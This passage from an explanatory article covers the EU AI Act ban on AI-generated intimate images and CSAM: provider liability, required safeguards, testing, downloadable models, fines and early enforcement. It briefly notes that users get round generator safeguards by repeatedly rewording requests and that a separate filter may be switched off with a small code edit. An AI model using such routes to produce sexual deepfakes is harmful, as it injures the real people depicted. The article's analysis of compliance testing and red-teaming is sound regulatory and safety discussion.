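For companies that provide a generator, the ban applies in two situations, as the law firm Cooley explains:

1. The company intends the system to make such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

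A "nudifier" app falls under the first. A general image generator, such as the one in ChatGPT, could fall under the second. An organisation that only uses a generator breaks the ban if it sets out to make the forbidden material, but not if the generator produces some by accident. The ban has no exemption for systems that were already on the market.

The regulation's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, list possible safeguards. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. OpenAI already describes a similar set of safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

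The recitals don't set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a particular test before release, but it would be hard to show that safeguards "demonstrably" work without testing them. Companies must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards without significant technical changes. These seem to include repeatedly rewording a request, and a test with one attempt per prompt provides little evidence of whether safeguards withstand that.

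OpenAI's published results for Images 2.5 don't show how often sexual images of real people get through, so they don't establish whether the model complies. A separate figure for likeness, like the one OpenAI gave for Sora 2, would have been more useful.

### The limits of the ban

The ban on intimate images covers pictures that show sexually explicit activity or intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed female breasts. It doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly nude people that show neither, so it would allow many of Grok's bikini pictures, though other laws might still forbid them. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, gives a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini as an example of the images that caused the outcry behind the ban.

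Cartoonish images are also exempt. So are changes to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background, that don't expose more of the person or alter the sexual activity.

Downloadable models are a harder case. Under the recitals, corrective measures are judged in light of how the company released the model, to allow for the maker's lack of control. Retraining a model on pornography would probably be a significant technical change, for which the maker might not be responsible. Switching off a separate filter may take only a small code edit. If that doesn't count as significant, a removable filter might not be an adequate safeguard on its own, and the maker would have to change the model itself.

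The regulation's ban on CSAM shouldn't prevent the use of a system where national law provides a defence for activities carried out with a legal right, and the recitals give red-teaming to check compliance as an example. Testers still have to find out whether their own country provides such a defence. Britain's new law lets ministers authorise such tests but doesn't require companies to run them.

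From the same day, companies whose generators were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must also mark the output as AI-generated in machine-readable form, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine for breaking this rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaking the ban on intimate images and CSAM, it is €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher.

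National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, The Brussels Times reports. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services. It also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version could clarify how much testing a company must do.

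Enforcement has started unevenly. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed the national bodies meant to oversee the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and the appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.
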